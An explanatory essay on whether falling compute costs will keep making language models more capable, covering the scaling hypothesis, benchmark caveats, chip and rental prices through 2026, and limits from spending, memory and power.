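# Whether cheaper compute will make language models more capable, through larger models and models working together

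## What is the claim, and what terms does it rest on?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Software picks one, adds it to the passage and runs the network again. Chatbots and coding assistants produce their answers this way. Over the past several years developers have made these models much larger, and the larger ones have abilities that the smaller ones lacked.

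Many people in the industry expect computing to keep getting cheaper, so that developers will train larger models and run many of them together. They expect new capabilities to follow without a breakthrough in the basic design of the network. This is a weaker claim than the one that gets most of the attention, which is that scaling will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people at any mental task. It is weaker because extra computing could add many new abilities without producing AGI.

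### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Scaling up* (Our World in Data, 2025) estimates that four tokens make about three English words. A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, and its size is the number of parameters it has. The parameters start out random. During pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, an algorithm adjusts them a little at a time to make the model better at predicting the next token in an enormous body of text. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, was pretrained on almost 13 trillion tokens, more than 2,000 times the text of the English Wikipedia. Researchers track pretraining with the loss, a measure of how bad the model's predictions are.

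Compute is the arithmetic that all this takes, and by extension the chips that do it. The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, set out a simple way to count. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition for every token, so running the model costs 2 FLOP per parameter per token. Training also needs a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, and that brings the cost to 6. For GPT-3:

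6 × 175 billion parameters × 300 billion tokens ≈ 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP

That is its training compute, which the developer has to supply only once. The count leaves out the attention operation, which was usually less than a tenth of the total for models of that period. Grok 3, which xAI released in 2025, used roughly 1,500 times as much training compute, based on Our World in Data's figure.

Inference compute is the compute a trained model uses each time someone runs it. GPT-3 needs about 350 billion FLOP per token, so OpenAI could have generated about 900 million answers of 1,000 tokens each with the compute it used to train the model. If compute gets cheaper, a developer can train a bigger model, which also makes every later answer more expensive. The developer can also let an existing model write more before it answers, or run many copies at once.

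### The four links

Spelled out, the claim is a chain:

1. Compute gets cheaper.
2. Developers therefore use more of it.
3. More compute produces better single models and better groups of models.
4. None of this requires a new architecture.

Chips could stop improving per dollar, or shortages of memory and electricity could cancel out the gains. Compute would then stop getting cheaper, but language models might still become more capable, since rich companies can keep buying more compute at a constant price for a while.

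The claim assumes that cheaper compute causes developers to use more of it. According to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI updated in November 2026, AI chip performance per dollar has risen 49% a year since 2023, while the training compute of leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Falling prices therefore do not account for all of the growth in compute. If much of the rest comes from bigger budgets, growth will slow when budgets stop growing, even if chips keep getting cheaper.

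More compute could also stop being worth buying, because loss might keep falling without making models more useful, or because each further improvement might cost more than anyone would spend. Ten copies of a model working together may well beat one copy, but they cost about ten times as much to run, so the fair comparison is with a single model given ten times the compute.

The link about architecture is the hardest to test, because a believer in scale can answer any failure by saying that a larger model will succeed. Strong evidence against the link would be an ability that doesn't improve while compute grows a thousandfold, or a new architecture that acquires an ability with far less compute than existing ones need. Evidence for the link is easier to find, since every ability that an existing design acquires after somebody said it couldn't removes one objection.

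### What a benchmark score shows

Most of the evidence about whether a model is "better" comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with an agreed way of marking the answers. A score shows only what share of those questions a particular model got right when run in a particular way.

A model's performance depends a good deal on how it is run. With the same parameters, GPT-3 scored 76.2% on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, when the prompt contained no examples, and 86.4% when it contained several worked examples.

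Another problem with test scores is contamination, which happens when the web text a model learns from includes the test questions. Brown and colleagues tried to filter these overlaps out of GPT-3's training text, but later found that a bug had let some through, and they could not afford to train the model again. Instead, they rescored it on only the questions with no detectable overlap. Its score on LAMBADA barely changed, from 86.4% to 86.0%, but its score on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, fell from 82.3% to 79.3%. They left out several language-modelling tests because nearly all of the text had been in the training data.

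Scores can also mislead about when a model gains an ability. If a test gives no credit for nearly right answers, steady improvement may look like a sudden new ability. Some researchers raise this objection to reports of abrupt leaps in larger models. Benchmarks also do not measure anything their designers did not think to test.

### Where the claim came from

The usual starting point is a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson*, in which Rich Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that can use more computation eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge. He wrote that the "ultimate reason" is that the cost of a unit of computation keeps falling exponentially. In chess, massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods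 beat systems full of hand-written knowledge about words and the vocal tract. Sutton named search and learning as the two families of methods that seem to scale without limit.

Sutton supports the early links in the argument better than the last one. In his history, the methods that won were often new. He urges researchers to look for methods that scale, but he never says that they already have all the methods they will need.

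Gwern Branwen (2020) gave that bolder idea its best-known statement a year later in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, written in response to GPT-3. In the strong version he described, once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can "simply train ever larger NNs" (neural networks) and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge by itself. In the weak version, which he attributed to the laboratory DeepMind, compute matters a great deal but people still have to invent the right algorithms piece by piece.

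Branwen explains why predicting text could lead to something like intelligence by describing what a model gains at each stage. It improves quickly at first by learning letter frequencies and spelling, but later gains are tiny. For example, choosing "she" over "he" in a sentence about somebody named Janelle improves the average prediction by less than 0.02 bits per character, yet any reader notices the mistake. Branwen argues that the remaining gap between a model and a human predictor at that point is mostly due to reasoning and knowledge of the world, so a model that closes the gap must have acquired them.

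He also listed reasons to doubt that this would work in practice. It might take more text than exists, a model might keep absorbing facts without ever learning to reason, or abstraction might need an entirely different architecture. GPT-3 largely persuaded him otherwise, but when he asked what a further large drop in loss would bring, he said he did not know. That question is still hard to answer, because a scaling law, the fitted formula that links compute to results, most directly forecasts loss, not which abilities come with a lower loss.

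The idea of models working together treats a trained model as a worker that can be copied, so cheap compute buys more workers as well as a better one. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, calls the end point "a country of geniuses in a data center". In an early 2026 interview with him, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Patel pointed out that copies can share everything they know and that an employer who has vetted one can simply take on more. The copies might vote on an answer, criticise each other's drafts or split up a job. Sutton's argument doesn't involve teams of language models, and the closest thing in Branwen's is competition between game-playing systems during training.

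### Same design, new method, new architecture

Whether the claim is true depends on what counts as new, and it helps to sort improvements by how much of the network they change.

GPT-3 is the standard example of scaling up an existing design. Brown and colleagues reused GPT-2's architecture and increased the number of parameters from 1.5 billion to 175 billion. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, GPT-2 scored about 4%, while GPT-3 scored 14.6% with no examples in the prompt and 29.9% with examples. The team also changed the attention pattern in some layers and filtered the training text more carefully, so GPT-3 is not quite a pure example of scaling.

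A new method changes a model's data, its training or how it is run, but not its basic design. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a clear example. Researchers took an existing model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and used reinforcement learning to train it on problems in mathematics, code and logic, without showing it how to reason. The model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and simple rules checked whether each answer was correct and in the required format. Training then made the model more likely to write the sort of answer that had scored above the average of the 16. Over 10,400 training steps, its answers grew much longer, and it began to check and revise its own work. Its score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of several answers raised the score to 86.7% without further training.

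The transformer is the example of a new architecture, and nearly all leading language models still use it. Many earlier systems were recurrent networks, which process a passage one token at a time. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, which drops recurrence and relies on attention, an operation that lets each token draw directly on the others. A transformer can process a whole passage at once during training, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel, although the work grows with the square of the passage's length. It beat the best previous English-to-German translation results by more than 2 points on BLEU, a standard scale for translation quality. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) estimated from the 2017 paper's English-to-French figures that the transformer cut the compute needed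 for a given result at least 20-fold.

Mixture-of-experts models, which use only a few of their many sub-networks for each token, are one borderline case. People often call them an architecture, but they keep the transformer's basic design, so they belong with the new methods.

Much of the dispute is about how to classify that middle group. Reinforcement learning on reasoning can be counted as another way of using compute, since DeepSeek's run used more than five million sampled answers and started from a model that was already large. Amodei takes this view, and told Patel that he sees the same scaling in reinforcement learning as in pretraining. But it can equally be counted as a new idea, without which the same compute would have achieved much less. The literal claim is only that no new architecture is needed, so it allows for new methods. Yet if every advance depends on someone thinking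 of a new method, cheaper compute doesn't produce those advances, or at least not by itself.

The effects of scale and of new ideas also can't be separated cleanly. Sanderson and colleagues divide innovations into those that help at any scale and those that help mainly at large scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found in small experiments that the transformer's advantage over an older recurrent design widens as compute grows. An idea can help only a little until a laboratory has a lot of compute, and in that case there is no single correct way to divide the credit between the idea and scale.

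### The two camps

One camp, whose most prominent members work at AI companies, expects scaling roughly as it is done now to bring models to human level and beyond. Amodei told Patel that he still holds the view he wrote down in 2017 as "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis", that compute, data, training time and a training goal that scales matter far more than clever techniques. The other camp expects the present design to stall before reaching human level and looks to a different one. Its best-known member, Yann LeCun, left Meta to build "world models" at his own company (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*).

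Sceptics often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. TechSpot reported that 76% of the 475 researchers surveyed thought adding computing power and data to current models was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to AGI. News of the survey appeared in early 2025, when reasoning models were only months old, and it concerned AGI, a higher bar than new capabilities. The wording also makes it unclear where the middle group stands. Fortune (2025) gives the proposition as "scaling up current approaches", and a researcher who expected a lot from reinforcement learning on transformers could have answered either way.

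## Is compute getting cheaper?

A developer can buy chips, rent them by the hour, or pay another company for a model's answers, and the three prices have not moved together. Between early 2023 and late 2025, the computing power a dollar's worth of chips provided grew about 2.5-fold. Chip rental prices then rose for most of 2026. Meanwhile, the cost of getting a model to a given test score fell about 13-fold a year, mostly for reasons other than chips.

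### What a dollar spent on chips buys

Epoch AI estimated how much performance buyers got for their money in each quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. It divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in a quarter by the total price of those chips:

performance per dollar = sum of (performance × units sold) ÷ sum of (price × units sold)

The average is calculated from sums over 24 chips, so a popular chip affects it more than a rare one. Performance here means the peak speed on a chip's specification sheet, multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip works on. Without that adjustment, a chip that did twice as many operations on numbers with half as many bits would appear to perform twice as well.

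On this scale of performance per dollar, Nvidia's H100, the main AI chip of 2023 and 2024, scores 1 at its 2025 price of $26,000. Buyers spent about $60 billion on AI chips in the last quarter of 2025, including $32 billion on Nvidia's GB300, which scores 2.33, and $15.5 billion on its GB200, which scores 1.76. The average across all chips that quarter was about 2.3, up from about 0.9 in the first quarter of 2023. A trend line through all twelve quarters rises 49% a year after inflation, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years.

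Performance per dollar improved by only 6% a year until mid-2024, because most of the money went on the H100, whose price barely moved. It then began to roughly double each year as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300, took over the market. Because the data include only one big change of generation, the 49% could easily have been higher or lower if the series had started or stopped a year earlier. A longer comparison gives some support to that figure. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did at its launch in 2016 but is about 200 times as fast, so it offers about 37 times the performance per dollar, an improvement of just under 50% a year over nine years.

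Real workloads rarely reach a chip's peak speed because software, memory and the links between chips slow them down. The prices cover only the chip or module, not the rest of the server, electricity or buildings. The series ends before 2026, when memory became much more expensive.

Google's TPU v6e scores 5.88 on the same scale, two and a half times the GB300's score. Part of the gap exists because Epoch AI priced Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners, whereas Nvidia's prices include its large profit margin. If competition forced Nvidia to accept less profit, buyers could get cheaper compute even if chips didn't improve.

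### What an hour on a chip costs

Many AI companies rent their chips, either from the big cloud companies or from "neoclouds" such as CoreWeave and Nebius, which specialise in AI chips. The research firm SemiAnalysis tracks rental prices by surveying more than 100 buyers and sellers each month. It records the middle half of the prices they report and checks those against completed deals, a few of which it arranges itself. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that the rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026.

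That reversed a long decline. In the price history published with SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, these contracts fell from $2.70 to $3.40 in the first half of 2023 to between $1.45 and $1.95 in October 2025. By April 2026 the range had risen to $2.10 to $2.70, roughly its level two years earlier. The firm's composite index, which also includes the prices cloud companies post for hourly use, hardly moved over the winter. Providers seldom change their posted prices. When demand rises they run out of chips instead, and by February they had no H100s left to rent by the hour.

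The rent of the ageing H100 rose while much better chips were coming out. Before late 2025, most people in the business expected it to fall, since Blackwell chips do the same work for less money. But the purchase price of new chips and the rent of existing ones depend on different things. In the short run, the number of working chips is nearly fixed, because companies need time to make them, install them and connect them to power. If customers want more hours than all those chips can supply, they bid up the rent of old chips too. Blackwell chips push down H100 rents only once there are enough of them to meet demand.

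In early 2026, compute was in short supply, and customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. SemiAnalysis attributed much of the new demand to image and video generation and to AI agents, which run for many steps and use far more tokens than chatbots. It estimated that AI tools could be worth five to ten times what they cost to use, in which case customers would accept a large price rise before cutting back. Higher hardware prices also limited supply. Contract prices for two common types of memory were heading for four and five times their level of a year earlier, and server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost. As a result, some operators delayed or dropped their plans.

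Rental prices for AI chips kept rising into the autumn. Scott (2026), in *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*, reported that Nebius would charge 17% to 21% more for hourly use of four Nvidia chips from 1 October. EconoTimes (2026), in *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, reported that H100s rented for $2.74 an hour in actual deals in mid-October, well below the median advertised price of $3.53.

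In November chip rental prices fell, at least for a while, and The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". SpaceX, which develops the Grok models and also rents out chips, cut its price for Blackwell chips in small clusters from $15–$15.50 an hour to $10–$12, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 older H200s, and SpaceX began offering them to others at about 23% below the market rate. In early December The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reported that some start-ups appeared to have rented more servers than they could use.

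SemiAnalysis recorded a 10% fall in November in contract rents for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 chips, the first monthly fall on record for most of those contracts. The firm attributed the fall to a growing supply of shorter leases, according to *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. For most of the year, large AI companies had taken nearly all new chips on five-year contracts, leaving few for anyone who wanted them for a year or two. Nvidia and its partners were now preparing more than 600 megawatts of capacity, mostly for leases of one to three years, and SpaceX was building up to 3 gigawatts. New US export rules had also left about 300 megawatts, previously rented to customers abroad, in need of new tenants.

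Musk replied that rents were still rising steeply for large clusters with fast connections between the chips, and falling mainly for clusters of fewer than 5,000 chips with slower connections. SpaceX rents out chips, so he has an interest in saying this, but it was also trying to rent chips from others to run Grok so that it could keep its Colossus 2 data centre for training. If Musk is right, the fall in rents matters more for running finished models, much of which smaller clusters can do, than for the largest training runs, which need many thousands of chips working as one machine.

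Companies that track rents saw little sign of collapsing demand. The head of markets at one of them, Ornn, called the dip a one-off in an interview relayed by *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), an article on a Ukrainian technology site. Ornn put the rent for Nvidia's B200 at $8.92 an hour in early December, up from $6.38 three months earlier. SemiAnalysis reported a rise from $5.52 to $6.62. Both increases are compatible with the November falls, because rents had climbed so far in the autumn that they could drop well below their peak and still be higher than in late summer.

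These rents are far above the cost of owning a chip. At the December rates, a cloud company could earn back its investment in about nine months, according to *AI核心指标尚未亮红灯 GPU租赁需求韧性超预期* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 中财网. Margins like that attract new suppliers, who push rents down. Nvidia has offered guarantees of up to $118 billion to support its cloud customers and keep sales going, which may have helped these suppliers. If chips arrive faster than data centres can use them, rents could fall a good deal further. But for most of 2026, compute was getting more expensive for anyone who had to sign a new lease.

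### What a given test score costs

People who use models rather than build them mostly care about what an answer costs, which Roodman and Bye (2026) call the "price of thought". Their article, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, summarizes a longer Epoch AI study. The study tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill over three years. On average, that cost fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell faster on mathematics (16- to 19-fold a year) and more slowly on game-based puzzles (7- to 10-fold).

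The most striking example is GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology. In January 2025 a model from OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% at an average cost of $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question, a 725-fold drop. This decline of more than 80-fold a year is far faster than the average, partly because a score of 75% had only recently been reached when the comparison began. The cost of a newly reached score falls at a rate of about 75-fold a year at first, slowing to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a score can charge extra for it until competitors catch up.

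Earlier estimates were higher still. In 2025, Epoch AI found that the price per token fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. But reasoning models write long chains of thought before answering, so an answer can still be expensive even when each token is cheap.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, avoided that problem by multiplying the tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price on offer at the time. They fitted the cost of a test run against the model's score and the date, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. Their main results cover only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. For those, the cost of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond (range 2.4 to 11.5) and 11.7-fold a year on a mock version of the AIME mathematics contest (range 5.3 to 25.9). On SWE-bench Verified,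 a test of repairing real software, they had only 13 data points, and the result is compatible with no fall.

So 13-fold is at the high end, and 5- to 13-fold is a safer estimate. Two readers raised further doubts in the comments under Roodman and Bye's article. Nils Lehr pointed out that AI companies lose money, so investors may be paying for part of the price cuts. Such a subsidy surely makes AI look cheaper than it is, but it makes prices fall year after year only if it keeps growing. A company that went from charging the full cost to charging a tenth of it would cut its price 10-fold once, which is less than the average yearly drop the study found.

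The other reader, Mira, argued that a benchmark question leaves out most of the cost of real work, including failed attempts, checking, and the time of whoever approves the result. She expects the cost of a finished, checked task to fall much more slowly. That seems right wherever people still do the checking, since their wages don't fall 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye accept that benchmarks imperfectly represent what customers pay, and say their numbers "should not be read as exact".

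### Why answers get cheaper faster than chips

Chips can account for only a small part of this. Yearly improvements multiply, so their shares have to be compared on a logarithmic scale:

ln 1.49 ÷ ln 13 ≈ 0.40 ÷ 2.56 ≈ 0.16

A 49% yearly gain in chips explains about a sixth of a 13-fold yearly fall in costs, measured on a logarithmic scale. Better chips alone would take more than six years to cut costs 13-fold. The other five sixths amount to a further 8.7-fold fall each year.

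Gundlach and colleagues tried to split the total fall in prices into its causes using open-weight models, which anyone may download and run. Many companies sell access to the same open model, so none of them can charge much more than it costs to run. The researchers therefore took the fall in open-model prices as a measure of technical progress. They divided out an older Epoch AI estimate of chip improvement, a 30% yearly fall in the cost of a given performance, and called the rest algorithmic progress. They attributed any faster fall in the market as a whole to shrinking profit margins. This method splits their estimates as follows.

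| Yearly fall in the cost of a given score | GPQA Diamond | Mock AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Better chips | 1.43-fold (21%) | 1.43-fold (15%) |
| Better methods | 3.2-fold (70%) | 3.3-fold (48%) |
| Thinner profit margins | 1.2-fold (9%) | 2.5-fold (37%) |
| Total | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |

The percentages are shares on the logarithmic scale. Both tests give an estimate of about 3-fold for better methods, but the estimate depends on which models are included. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open model, instead of only those that were better value than earlier ones, the cost of a given GPQA Diamond score fell just 1.2-fold a year, less than the improvement in chips alone.

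Chip rents and token prices moved in opposite directions during 2026, as Phillips (2026) noted in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*. By Parekh's figures, B200 rents rose 48% between late August and late November, while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%. Cheaper chip time therefore cannot have caused that fall in token prices.

Smaller models were one of the main reasons prices fell in the early years. A model an eighth of the size needs about an eighth of the arithmetic per token. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated that GPT-4 had 1.8 trillion parameters and its successor GPT-4o about 200 billion. OpenAI hadn't published the second figure, so Erdil inferred it from the model's speed and price, and warned that it could be off by a factor of two. GPT-4 cost $60 per million output tokens, while GPT-4o cost $10 and ran much faster.

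Developers can improve a small model by training it on far more text than its size would normally call for. This makes training less efficient, but a company that expects to serve millions of customers recovers the money because each answer costs less. Developers can also use distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a large one. In the simplest form, the large model writes high-quality training examples and the developer trains the small model on them. A developer with full access to the large model can also train the small one to copy the large model's probabilities for each possible next token, which carry more information than the one token that appears in the text. Erdil thought it likely that both GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were distilled from larger models.

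Distillation makes cheap small models depend on expensive large ones, because someone has to pay for the large model before anyone can copy its abilities. Erdil also expected very small models to lose track of long texts and miss the complex patterns needed for hard problems, and he gave an 80% chance that most of the next generation of models would be larger than GPT-4. A small model that matches a larger one's benchmark score may therefore still be worse at other work.

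Mixture-of-experts models save computing by leaving most of the network idle. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, they were the best value among open models at medium and high scores, while ordinary models were cheaper at the lowest scores. The researchers caution that the mixture-of-experts models were often newer, so other improvements may explain some of their advantage.

Better software also lowers the cost of running models. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens. In a statement quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI said it had reduced the cost of serving its models by 20% through related work and by training GPT-5.6 to write better kernels, the low-level programs that carry out each operation on the chip. That saving is too small to account for the 80% price cut. OpenAI also credited improvements to the model and the software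 around it, as Latent Space reported, and said the cheaper service involved "no change in intelligence". Competition may also have played a part, since Luna's input price had matched that of Anthropic's cheapest model at the time and the cut brought it down to a fifth of that.

### A cheaper old ability is not a new one

The 13-fold figure covers only scores that some model had already reached. When Luna matched 75% on GPQA Diamond for a fraction of a cent, far more people could afford that level of performance, but the best models did not become more capable as a result. By contrast, Gundlach and colleagues found that running whichever model held the record on a test became 3 to 18 times as expensive each year. This estimate is rough because only a handful of models ever held the record on each test.

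Both trends can happen at once. In the researchers' illustration, the price of inference falls 10-fold, but improving the best score by one percentage point takes 100 times as much inference, so the new record costs 10 times as much as the old one. In an extreme case, OpenAI ran a version of o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, at about $3,000 a task.

Some of the progress on benchmarks has come from spending more on each answer. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of a test run constant, GPQA Diamond scores improved only about half as fast. The difference was much smaller on the mathematics and software tests. The researchers suggest this is because reinforcement learning, which can improve a model without making each token more expensive to produce, helped more on those tests.

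Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* argues that even when a new ability needs a lot of inference compute at first, its cost soon drops. A company can spend a great deal to show that something is possible and expect it to be affordable within a year or two. Lower prices may also help to produce new abilities, because the 30 cents that paid for one GPQA answer in January 2025 would now pay for about 725 of the same standard. The benefit depends on how well developers can turn hundreds of attempts into one result that is better than any of them.

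## How much of the growth in compute comes from lower prices, and how long can it last?

Most of the growth comes from spending. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, while the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. The difference is the improvement in what a dollar buys:

5 ÷ 3.5 ≈ 1.43

That is 43% more compute per dollar each year, close to the 49% a year that chips have gained since 2023. On a logarithmic scale, spending's share of the growth is:

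ln 3.5 ÷ ln 5 ≈ 1.25 ÷ 1.61 ≈ 0.78

So higher spending explains nearly four fifths of the growth in compute, and getting more compute per dollar explains the rest. Spending's share would be about 90% if compute grows fourfold a year and about 70% if it grows sixfold, which are the two ends of Epoch AI's 90% range.

Training compute has risen about 10,000-fold since 2020. At these rates, higher spending alone would have raised it about 1,300-fold, and more compute per dollar alone would have raised it about 8-fold. If budgets stopped growing today and compute per dollar kept rising by 49% a year, a tenfold increase in training compute would take 5.8 years (ln 10 ÷ ln 1.49). At the past rate of growth, it would take 1.4 years.

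The spending figure is less certain for recent models. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds that the cost of the most expensive training run in Epoch AI's database has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023. Growth of 3.5-fold a year would have raised it more than 60-fold by July 2026. Costs may have grown more slowly than that, but the database probably also lacks some of the newest runs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that data on closed models have been limited since early 2025.

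OpenAI's compute budget provides a check that doesn't depend on the cost of single training runs. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as in 2025. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's computing capacity to grow about fourfold that year. Higher spending would then again account for 79% of the growth in compute (ln 3 ÷ ln 4), although this budget also covers serving customers.

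### The current pace

The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about 6-fold in 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's H100 after the release of ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant, and the data do not yet include sales of Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

The leading developers' compute is growing faster than the chip market. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and related infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power capacity at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts two years later. Epoch AI estimates that this raised OpenAI's computing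 power from the equivalent of about 100,000 H100 chips to 1.7 million.

Capacity to run AI agents rose 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity rose 2.6-fold. The difference comes mainly from memory. To produce each token, a chip has to fetch from memory the model's parameters and the KV cache, a stored record of the text so far. An agent that reads files and runs programs soon builds up a very long text, yet often writes only a few hundred tokens at each step, according to the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. A chip can therefore lack the memory to run more agents while much of its arithmetic capacity is idle. *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026) calls this limit a "memory capacity wall" and identifies the links between chips as the next bottleneck.

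New chips have improved greatly in both respects. Nvidia's B300 has 288 GB of high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor, while the older H200 has 141 GB. Nvidia also links 72 of its newest chips into a single rack. The news site Forkast reports that in Artificial Analysis' agent benchmark, one of these racks ran 91,507 agents per megawatt at 20 tokens a second each, roughly 20 times as many as the H200. The benchmark allows the software shortcuts that real services use, such as reusing the KV cache, so the result reflects more than the chips' peak speed. Counting FLOP therefore understates how quickly the capacity to run many models together is growing. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on leading models.

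### Why cheaper use can raise total spending

In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because cheap steam power was worth using for more things. The same can happen with compute. If the price of an answer halves and customers buy three times as many, they spend 50% more. According to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026), compute costs for AI are falling, but usage is growing faster, so total spending keeps going up.

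This rebound effect also helps explain why the price of renting chips rose for most of 2026 while answers got cheaper. Better software and smaller models get more useful work out of an hour on a chip, so customers are willing to pay more for that hour. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

Lower prices explain only part of the growth in demand. Models also got better, and a company that starts using a coding agent because it finally works would probably have paid the old price. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, when, according to Epoch AI, demand grew explosively, particularly for coding and agents. Total usage figures combine the effects of price and quality, so we can't tell from them how large the rebound is.

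Whatever causes this demand, the revenue from it pays for more compute. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). Revenue may not keep growing so fast, since Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's had hardly changed in two months.

### Money

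OpenAI and Anthropic can outgrow the rest of the industry for a while by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI estimates that they used 15% to 20% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If they start at 20% and quadruple their compute each year while the world total triples, their share will double in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five.

After that, they can grow only about as fast as the world's supply of compute. To keep quadrupling that supply every year with chips that improve by 49% a year, investment would have to grow 2.7-fold a year (4 ÷ 1.49). Starting from about $1 trillion in 2027, investment would pass $7 trillion in 2029, or about 7% of what the world economy produces today. Epoch AI thinks growth like that is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

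Borrowing can put off the problem. Anthropic announced a $50 billion expansion plan in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. A separate company borrows up to $34.5 billion to buy Google's TPU chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays its lenders from the rent. Broadcom, which benefits when more of these chips are used, covers part of the lenders' losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the protected debt but wanted 8.5% on the other $4.5 billion, which lacks this protection and ranks last for repayment.

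Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for Anthropic in 2026, but the arrangement depends on financially strong suppliers agreeing to share the risk. The big cloud companies have less spare cash than they did. In June, Epoch AI projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. They would then have to borrow, raise money from shareholders or draw on savings to keep expanding.

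### Power, chips and time

Electricity has not stopped the growth so far. The record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. A one-gigawatt site costs about $38 billion to build and equip but only $0.9 billion a year to operate, so a large rise in electricity prices would add little to the total cost. Companies have more trouble finding sites with permits and a large grid connection than paying for electricity. Building at this scale takes about two years.

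The supply of chip components is a tighter limit for now. An AI chip needs a processor made on an advanced production line, high-bandwidth memory, and packaging that joins the two. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's supply of this memory and packaging, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. They can get more processors by outbidding phone and PC makers, but they already buy nearly all the memory, so suppliers have to build or expand factories to make more.

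Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, and then memory became the main one. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027 (*Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*, 2026). The four companies' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three manufacturers.

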